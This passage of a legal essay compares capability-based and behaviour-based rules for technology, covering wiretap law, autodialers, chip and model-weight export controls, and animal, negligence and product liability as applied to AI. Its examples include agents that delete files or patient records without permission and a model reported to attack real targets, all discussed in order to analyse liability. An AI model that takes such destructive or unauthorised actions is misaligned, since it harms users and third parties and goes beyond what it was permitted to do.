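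California's legislature has left the main question open. In August 2026 it unanimously passed a bill to end private lawsuits under a different part of the Act, which covers "pen registers", devices that record whom someone contacts but not what they say. The governor signed it, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) notes that the bill leaves section 631 untouched, and ZwillGen expects some plaintiffs to recast their claims to fit that section. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) reported in February that the California Court of Appeal had yet to rule on how the Act applies to online technology. Judge Vince Chhabria has called the Act's wording a "mess" and asked the legislature to rewrite it.

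### Devices made mainly for spying

Federal law regulates the sale of eavesdropping equipment according to the equipment's main purpose. Under 18 U.S.C. 2512, which dates from 1968, it is a crime to make, sell, own or advertise a device if you know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. A microphone hidden in a fountain pen is a typical example. An ordinary tape recorder can also record people secretly, but its design is mainly useful for other purposes.

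This standard is stricter than the Betamax rule but more lenient than the capability test. It bans devices whose main use is spying, even if they have a few lawful uses, but not every device that can be used to spy. Prosecutors have applied it to software as well as hardware. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly intercepted calls and messages, pleaded guilty under this law and paid a $500,000 fine.

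Products that are useful partly because they are discreet are harder to classify. Granola makes an AI notetaker that captures a meeting's sound from the user's computer. A lawsuit in California alleges that the company advertises the absence of a visible bot. People buy it mainly to take notes, so it probably isn't "primarily useful" for secret interception, even if some customers use it secretly. For the same reason, such a standard would cover a program built only for breaking into networks but not a general-purpose AI model that was better at it.

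### When every smartphone was an autodialer

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the recipient has consented. Each unlawful call can cost the caller $500. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that has the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them.

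In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that administers the Act, decided that capacity included what equipment could do after someone added software. It excluded equipment that could become an autodialer only in theory, such as a rotary-dial phone, but a smartphone needs only an app to become one. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington considered a host who invites ten people to a party by group text without first getting their consent. On the FCC's reading, the host would owe at least $5,000, even if the phone had never dialled a random number. The court set that reading aside as unreasonable because Congress couldn't have meant to cover a device that most Americans carry.

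A device's present ability is what it can do as it stands, and its potential ability is what it could do after someone changed it. The court thought these labels mattered less than how much work the change would take. A machine that becomes an autodialer at the flip of a switch is very different from one that would need rebuilding. Software makes this distinction hard to apply, because a download can quickly add abilities that once required new hardware.

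The same difficulty arises for a vendor that erases its recordings but could stop doing so with an update. If potential ability counted, every vendor would meet the capability test. *Javier* suggests that it doesn't count, since Breyer treated a tape recorder as having no capability of its own, although someone could fit one with a transmitter. An AI model that can do something dangerous only after further training raises the same question. A rule can settle it by specifying a budget for elicitation, which sets how much work a change may take before the resulting ability no longer counts.

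The Supreme Court narrowed the autodialer definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) without settling what "capacity" means. Noah Duguid had received texts warning of logins to a Facebook account linked to his number, though he had never had an account. He argued that any equipment that could store numbers and dial them automatically was an autodialer. The justices unanimously disagreed. The Court held that the equipment must be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers, and Facebook's system texted numbers linked to particular accounts. The Court noted that Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone. It excluded ordinary phones by specifying which ability mattered, so it did not have to decide how much modification was too much.

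A company might still own equipment with such a generator but never use the generator. In *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions* (2022), a student loan company had called a borrower's relatives from a stored list. Without deciding whether the equipment was an autodialer, another federal appeals court held that the company wasn't liable because it hadn't used random or sequential number generation to make those calls.

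## Export controls: technical limits and end use

Under autodialer law, judges disagreed about how much someone could modify a device before its "capacity" changed. Export control law mostly avoids that dispute by publishing numerical limits in advance. A company needs a licence from its government to export certain goods, software or technical knowledge if the product exceeds a limit on, for example, speed or precision.

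Many of these products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The main international list of dual-use products comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, but not China. Separate groups cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. Wassenaar's members must agree unanimously to change the list, and it has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Countries can also control products that aren't on the list, as the United States does with AI chips.

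American exporters look up their product on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. A typical entry, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covers superconducting magnets that can fully charge or discharge in less than a minute and that exceed limits on energy, diameter and magnetic field. The exporter then checks whether the entry requires a licence for the destination country.

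The buyer's intentions usually don't affect whether exporting a listed product requires a licence. Sales to a university and to a weapons laboratory in the same country would both need one, because the requirement depends on what the product can do. Intentions matter later, when officials decide whether to grant the licence and what conditions to attach.

### Catch-all rules

No list can include everything that would help a weapons programme, because much of it is ordinary equipment. Catch-all rules therefore require a licence for unlisted products when the exporter knows, or officials have warned it, that the buyer plans to use them in such a programme.

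Most of the American catch-all rules are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. One of them requires a licence for any product if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop, make or repair rockets or drones in certain countries, and can't find out their range. Part 744 also restricts sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people who can't receive some or all American products without a licence. Officials usually list them because of what they believe the buyers have done or may do.

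The European Union's equivalent is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted product if its national authority has told it that the product may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that could carry them. The same applies to military uses in a country under an arms embargo, and to parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that discovers such a purpose must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

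Catch-all rules depend on a forecast of what the buyer will do with a product rather than on the product's capabilities, so even a box of bolts can trigger one.

### What the maker had in mind

Many entries on American export control lists cover products that are "specially designed" for something. This standard falls between technical limits and end use, because it depends largely on what the maker was trying to produce.

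The US definition of "specially designed", in force since 2013, has two steps. Under the first, a product counts as specially designed if its development gave it the properties responsible for the performance or function in the list entry. A part, accessory or piece of software also counts if it is for use in or with a listed product. This step alone would cover every screw in a fighter jet, so the second step exempts many parts. Screws and other simple fasteners are exempt whatever they are for. Other parts are exempt if they do the same job, with an equivalent shape and fit, as a part in an unlisted product already in production, or if their developer knew during development that they would be for use in both listed and unlisted products.

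To use that last exemption, the developer needs documents from the time of development that show what it intended. A company that threw its records away might need a licence for a part that a competitor with records could export without one.

The test suits products with planned functions better than general-purpose AI models, because training can give a model abilities that its developer did not intend.

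### The dispute over intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members used similar wording to control hacking tools. Researchers had traced attacks on dissidents and journalists to spyware that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team sold to governments.

The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The new entries controlled systems for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

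Defensive researchers objected because their work involves much of the same technology. To convince a software company that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, then explains how the code works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The BIS proposal of May 2015 to put the entries into US law would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have had to wait for a licence while attackers exploited the flaw. Researchers also worried about talking to foreign colleagues in the same office, since US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. The proposal also threatened security companies' sales of tools that break into a customer's network with the customer's permission.

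BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal. In 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted technology that people exchange to report and fix vulnerabilities or to respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording about operating intrusion software to "command and control" and excluded tools that only install updates the device's owner has authorised.

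The United States put the amended entries into force in March 2022 with a broad exemption for cybersecurity exports. The exemption doesn't apply to many government buyers in certain countries, or when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to interfere with a computer system without permission. Officials had to write these limits on purpose into the exemption because a description of what the tools do could not separate attackers from defenders.

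### Calculating a chip's score

The limits on AI chips come closer to a pure capability rule. BIS gives each chip a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The score is therefore trillions of operations per second times the bit length.

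Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Including the bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. The H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its 8-bit score is the same. If a chip's score varies with the bit length, the highest one counts.

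Exporters calculate a chip's score from the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. They leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which Nvidia often includes in its advertised figures. Exporters therefore don't have to run the chip or spend weeks on elicitation.

The score is simple, but it measures arithmetic rather than the ability to do any particular harm. It is also an incomplete measure of how useful a chip is for AI, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

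### Chips made to fit the limit

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) set the Bureau of Industry and Security's first limits on AI chips. Under the new category, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but avoided the licence requirement by exchanging data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the H100's connections in the same way and sold the result as the H800.

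A year later BIS concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", though it didn't name them. The 2023 rule dropped the test for data exchange and kept the performance threshold, as the National Law Review explained. This change brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls.

BIS also wanted to stop buyers from avoiding the threshold by using more, smaller chips. Three chips that each score 1,600 have the same combined score as one that scores 4,800. The 2023 rule therefore added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A chip that scores 1,600 or more is in the top tier if its density is at least 5.92. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its advanced circuitry covers about 270 square millimetres or less.

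A lower tier covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt from both tiers if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so how a manufacturer advertises a chip can affect whether it needs a licence.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below 2,400. The chip measured about 814 square millimetres, so its density was only 2.9. Nvidia had to reduce performance much more to meet the new limits than it had for the A800 under the old ones, and the H20 kept only about 15% of the H100's score. But its memory was faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. This made it well suited to running trained models, because that work often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

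Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it still enabled AI, she would control its export the next day. But the government waited until April 2025 to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.

Chip designers who know the exact limit can comply by reducing whichever measured feature their customers need least. In 2022 that was the speed of data exchange between chips, and Chinese buyers lost little. The 2023 limits were harder to avoid but didn't cover memory speed. A vaguer rule would have been harder to design around, but honest exporters would also have found it harder to tell what they could sell.

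### Controlling a model by its training

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls from chips to models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), widely known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created category 4E091 for model weights. The category covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, if training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*).

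An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 would take about a month.

A developer can estimate how much computation a model's training will use before it begins, so a limit based on that amount can apply before anyone has tested the model. But training computation indicates what someone could do with the technology even less directly than a chip's score does. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability, and better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computation. The computation thresholds in AI safety laws have the same weakness.

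The rule did not control freely available weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one company in China, but not to publish them for everyone. The exemption is consistent with US export law, which generally does not control published information. However, a model is just as capable after its weights are published, and many more people can use it.

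BIS never enforced the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The controls on chips went back to what they had been in December 2024, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. But the category for weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore no longer has a separate export category for model weights, although catch-all rules may still apply to unpublished weights.

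### US chip controls at the end of 2026

Exporters still need a licence to send AI chips to China if the chips score above a set performance threshold, but the US government has become more willing to grant licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, provides for case-by-case review of chips that score below a higher threshold of 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet certain conditions. Applications for anything faster face a presumption of refusal.

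Nvidia's H200 scores 15,832 and AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. BIS mentions both chips as examples and requires that a chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The government appeared to have set its limits to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had earlier designed chips to meet the limits.

The conditions cover much more than the chip's performance. Exporters may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The buyer must screen people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give officials a list of remote users connected with China and several other countries.

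Licence requirements also apply to many other destinations. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to others. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without this licence if the exporter reports the sales.

Limits on shipping chips do not stop customers from renting them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. BIS had already noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and had asked for comments on possible rules.

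Three years later it adopted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

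According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined score above 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and share resources, to prevent a company from spreading the work across several sites. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to get one if they want to continue.

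The November rule therefore depends on both capability and end use. It applies only when the chips exceed one technical limit, the amount of computing power exceeds another, and the exporter knows who will use it.

### What the seller has to know

A technical limit treats a company designing medicines the same as an army designing missiles, because both could buy the same chip. Officials have to tell them apart when they review applications, which can delay or block a harmless sale. End-use rules can make such distinctions from the start. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, because BIS doesn't see the same threat in them. But a customer could later use the same chips to train an AI model, so applying the exemption requires knowing how the customer is using them.

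Under US export law, an exporter "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer knowledge if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. Some companies argued that similar wording in the 2022 chip rules effectively forced them to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it didn't expect a signed statement from every computer user in China. Exporters should consider the information that reaches them in the normal course of business and investigate further if something looks wrong.

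That is a reasonable limit on what a seller must do, but a buyer that hides its purpose or its parent company well enough can get the chips without the seller breaking the rule. BIS reported in 2023 that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It has since extended its rules to take into account where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. This makes evasion harder, but the seller still has to find out who the parent is.

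End-use rules can also cover products that pose little danger by themselves. One company objected that the 2022 rule could prohibit the sale of a standard laptop if someone were "using" it in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS replied that it had clearly defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion high-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. But the laptop's seller can't learn from that definition whether the buyer has such a system.

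A technical limit requires much less information about the buyer than an end-use control does. Smugglers can still lie about where a chip is going, but lying about its purpose doesn't change its performance, which a laboratory can check before the chip leaves the country.

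## Animals, products and negligence: liability for tendencies and conduct

An export officer has to forecast what a buyer will do with a chip. Courts have long handled a similar problem with animals. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite only if the owner knew what the dog tended to do.

The rules on animals come from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises them in its Restatement of Torts, and Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the current wording. Owners and possessors of wild animals are strictly liable for physical harm the animals cause. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that strict liability applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. A wild animal is one from a category that people haven't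 generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

Owners and possessors of other animals are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category. The harm must also result from those tendencies.

### An elephant and a dog

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus*, an English case from 1957, a small dog ran out barking as trained elephants walked past a booth. One elephant went after the dog and knocked down the booth, injuring a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law treats elephants as a dangerous species. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003), a model jury instruction, similarly makes keepers responsible "no matter how carefully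 they guard or restrain their animals".

In *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was delivering a package when the Goodfellows' dog slipped past its owner and bit her shoulder, and she needed several operations. Stephen Goodfellow testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. But two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl and throw itself against the window when they came to the house, so loudly that anyone at home would have noticed. The lower courts dismissed the case. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a jury should decide whether the Goodfellows should have known about this tendency, even though there was no evidence that the dog had bitten anyone before.

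### Why the rules differ

*The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) examines the usual reasons for treating the two kinds of animal differently. Many people keep dogs and so impose roughly the same modest risk on each other, but the few who keep tigers expose their neighbours to a danger that the neighbours don't impose in return. The same is true of people who keep a dog they know to be a biter. Strict liability also gives people a reason to consider whether to keep a dangerous animal at all, a decision that courts find hard to judge in a negligence case. Finally, the owner of an unusual animal gets most of the benefit while other people bear the risk.

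Simons thinks these reasons would justify broader rules than courts apply. When a peaceful dog bites someone for the first time, its owner has also enjoyed a benefit that the victim didn't share. About half of American jurisdictions have passed statutes that make owners strictly liable for dog bites even if they had no warning.

Strict liability for animals has two limits that matter for AI. First, it doesn't protect people who approach an animal to benefit from it. A neighbour mauled by a zoo's escaped tiger doesn't have to prove negligence, but a visitor to the zoo does. Second, the harm has to come from the danger that justified strict liability. An earlier edition of the Restatement gives the example of a tame bear that escapes and falls asleep on a dark road. If a car hits the bear, the keeper is liable to the driver only if the keeper was negligent.

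### Is a new model more like a tiger or a dog?

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* suggests that the law could treat an AI system and its owner like an animal and its owner. But a new model doesn't fit well into either legal category of animal, wild or domestic. Training a model to work with people resembles domestication, but people had lived with dogs for thousands of years before judges made the liability rules for animals, and knew roughly what to expect from an ordinary dog. Nobody has that kind of experience with a newly released model.

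The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI with keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. In a negligence case about a car accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts in AI cases to similarly avoid asking whether a company should have released a system whose abilities and goals it poorly understood. A company that had to pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent would have to consider that question itself.

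Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, because AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology can do. But under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use, so ignorance alone isn't enough. Lewis & Clark Law School gives the example of a farmer burning straw, where about 10% of fires escape despite every reasonable precaution. A propensity test could provide a comparable figure for a particular model in particular conditions. Whether AI is in common use depends on which activity a court considers, since many people use chatbots but few companies build the most advanced models.

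The wild-animal rule is close to regulation by capability. It classes an animal as dangerous largely because of what animals of its kind can do when unrestrained, and an animal's good record is no defence. The rule seems a reasonable match for a new agent with access to strangers' computers, where restraint may be the main protection. It fits less well for a chatbot that only drafts letters, which is more like a domestic animal such as a dog.

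The rule for domestic animals considers an animal's propensity only in comparison with others of its category. If the same rule applied to AI and every leading model deleted files without permission in 2% of jobs, that behavior would be normal for AI models. The rule would then cover none of them, although the public would be in more danger than if only one model did it. A court could compare the model with a different group. A Restatement comment, quoted by the Washington Court of Appeals in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), suggests that courts might one day consider whether one sex of a species is unusually dangerous. Courts could similarly separate agents from chatbots, but someone would have to choose the comparison group.

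In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) prefers to compare AI systems with employees. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, however carefully they chose and supervised them. A court that accepted this comparison wouldn't need to decide whether a model is more like a wild animal or a tame one.

### When test results count as knowledge

Like the dog at the window, a model that deletes files in a simulated office can show a dangerous tendency before it has hurt anyone. If the developer has published the result, it can hardly deny knowing about the behaviour, at least in the conditions it tested. Unpublished results can also be evidence of what a developer knew or could have known. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments served as evidence of the hazards they knew about or could have discovered.

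It is harder to decide how closely the test must match the harm. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had warned that the model was sometimes reckless, but not that it might do anything as severe as attacking real targets. A victim's lawyer would compare that warning to a dog's growl. Anthropic could answer that damaging a user's files and breaking into a stranger's network are different tendencies. Under the reasoning in *Flanders*, a jury would probably have to decide.

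Customers can also learn about a model's dangerous tendencies from published tests. The rules on animals apply to possessors as well as owners, so a company that read about such a tendency and deployed the model anyway could be in the position of a keeper. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Britain's Animals Act 1971 to users. It suggests that users may know an agent is dangerous if, for example, it lacks safeguards, but that they wouldn't be liable if it had never behaved dangerously before. That is a fair account of the rule for dogs. The Act doesn't require the keeper of a tiger to have had any warning, so the argument works only if AI agents are treated like dogs rather than tigers.

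### Negligence and the cost of precautions

Negligence is a judgement on the defendant's conduct. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

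Suppose an agent does a million jobs a year and wrongly deletes a customer's records in one job out of 10,000, with an average loss of $20,000. It would cause 100 wrongful deletions and $2 million in losses a year. Making the agent ask before deleting anything would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 90% of the losses, saving customers $1.8 million. A developer that knew this and didn't add this step would look careless.

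Evidence of tendency helps to estimate the probability of harm (*P*). Evidence of capability is more useful for estimating the size of the loss (*L*), because it shows how much damage the system could do. It also helps to establish which harms a developer should have foreseen. If tests show that a model can break into company networks, the developer should foresee that somebody will try to use it for that.

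Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that AI companies often claim they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision, which makes it harder for victims to prove that the harm was foreseeable. This defence shouldn't always succeed, because a developer can know that a model deletes files without knowing why. Companies may also deny knowing what a user intended. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. Even if that is true, the company may still have known how ChatGPT tends to respond to people who are planning violence.

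Weil's main objection to negligence is that a developer who takes all the usual precautions can escape liability even if it knows they will probably fail. This is slightly too pessimistic, because courts can find a whole industry's usual precautions inadequate. An American appeals court did so in 1932, in a case about tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings. But the victim has to identify a precaution that would have helped, which is difficult if nobody knows how to make the model safe.

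### Defects in design and warnings

American product liability law recognises manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, as well as design defects and inadequate warnings. An AI company's customers may all be using identical copies of the same model, so most disputes about models concern design or warnings.

In many states, a victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some states, including California, also let victims argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Foreseeable risks include predictable misuse, so a company can't defend a flimsy chair by arguing that customers shouldn't stand on it.

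Tests of two versions of a model can show whether a safer design was available. Suppose the version on sale wrongly deletes files in 2% of jobs, and a version that asks permission first wrongly deletes them in 0.1%. Capability tests would show how much the change reduces performance. If the safer version completes 97% of tasks and the version on sale completes 98%, the developer has little excuse for selling the less safe one. Capability tests can also show what misuse is possible and how little effort it takes.

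Warnings need to be specific enough to act on. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell a customer to back up a database before giving an agent access to it. A developer that has measured its agent's tendency to damage data could easily write a more specific warning.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that product liability fits best when a system works like a bounded tool and a defect in it causes the harm. It fits less well when a person and an agent have planned a long task together. For example, a user might have approved 40 steps before the agent deleted the wrong folder, and a court would have to examine what the user had agreed to.

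### ChatGPT as a defective product

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the parents call ChatGPT a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They are in effect presenting a tendency as a design defect. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, they allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage and that its design for keeping users engaged conflicted with its safety protocols.

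*Raine* is one of the similar lawsuits brought together by the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The February order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Four more followed in October, and the group behind them expects them to join the rest, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). When Mondaq described *Raine*, the court hadn't yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused the death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that the families were still pursuing their claims on 1 December.

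In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let claims about a chatbot's design and warnings go ahead in May 2025, but the companies settled before the court decided the claims. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's distinction between defects in the app and "ideas or expressions within the app". A chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user is hard to classify this way, because users encounter it only in the chatbot's words, but it may come from how the company trained the model.

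### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, and according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, this covers any AI. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It originally applied to products that came onto the market after that date, while the old rules covered only products from before it, so neither covered a product released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap by applying the directive to products released after 8 December.

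A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on the market. The European Union's legislators add in the preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm.

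Suppose an agent learns from a customer's reactions that deleting old files earns approval, and a year later it deletes the family's photographs. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, as it may have here. But they can't use that defence if the defect comes from software, or the lack of a safety update, that is still within their control. Being able to send updates counts as control, so the defence will rarely protect the developer of a hosted agent.

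Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would exclude some open-weight models.

### One deletion under five rules

A dental practice tells an AI agent to tidy its database. The agent runs short of storage and deletes six years of patient records. In one version of this example, the developer's tests had shown that the model deletes files without permission in 2% of jobs where storage is short, and the developer released it without fixing the problem or warning anyone. In another, the developer had no such result, either because thorough tests found nothing or because it never ran any.

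The current rules on animals wouldn't help the practice. They cover only physical harm, which probably doesn't include lost data, and the practice hired the agent for its own benefit, like the visitor at the zoo. The table shows what would happen under the existing rules on negligence and products, and under the animal rules if legislators adapted them to AI without these limits.

| Rule | Tests showed the tendency | Thorough tests found nothing | Nobody tested |
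|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, adapted to AI | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Domestic animals, adapted to AI | Developer pays if the tendency is abnormal for such models | Developer doesn't pay | Developer doesn't pay, unless it had other warnings |
| Negligence | Developer probably pays | Developer probably doesn't pay | Developer pays if a careful company would have tested |
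| US design defect | Developer pays if a safer design was available | Same, if the risk was foreseeable | Same, if the risk was foreseeable |
| EU directive, for private data | Developer pays if the agent was defective | Same, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | Same, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |

Under the design-defect rule, the developer's own test results matter less, because the agent is the same in all three columns. Anyone can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones, and asking for confirmation first is an obvious alternative design. But American courts often reject negligence and product claims for purely financial losses, so the practice might have to rely on its contract, which may limit what the developer owes.

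The practice couldn't claim under the EU directive because it used the records professionally, but a family that lost its photographs could. If the agent had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, the court would presume that it was defective, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. A contract can't exclude this liability.

Compensation for one deletion may also be too small to reflect the danger it reveals, since the same tendency could destroy a hospital's records. Weil proposes extra, punitive damages when a small harm shows that a system could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. If 1,000 of these small harms occur for every catastrophe, the extra damages could deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but the limit would be much lower if only ten occur.

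### When it pays not to look

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new agent has a dangerous tendency that would cause $50 million in losses if the developer released the agent without fixing it. A test that would reveal the tendency costs $200,000, and fixing it costs $3 million. Testing the agent, and fixing it if necessary, costs $500,000 on average, while releasing it untested causes average losses of $5 million.

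If developers are liable only for tendencies they knew about, a developer saves $500,000 by not testing, and its victims bear the $5 million loss. If developers are liable whether or not they knew, a developer saves $4.5 million by testing. The first rule also puts a developer that publishes its test results in a worse position than a competitor that never tested.

New York had a version of this problem for almost 20 years. In 2006 its highest court rejected a negligence claim by a carpenter who was working in a barn when a breeding bull charged him. Nobody had warned him that the bull was loose, but under the court's rule he could win only by proving that the owner knew, or should have known, that this particular bull was dangerous. The court overruled that decision in *Flanders*, finding that the rule gave owners "little reason to familiarize themselves" with how their animals might behave.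 Victims in New York can now also sue for negligence, which victims in at least 36 states could already do by 2015.

The law can respond to deliberate ignorance with constructive knowledge, treating people as if they knew something they ought to have known. Under the Restatement's second edition, people have "reason to know" a fact if the information they already have would lead a sensible person to infer it, and they "should know" it if a careful person would have found out. The current rule on dangerous animals uses "reason to know", so it would cover a developer that ignored customers' complaints about missing files, but perhaps not one that had received no complaints and run no tests.

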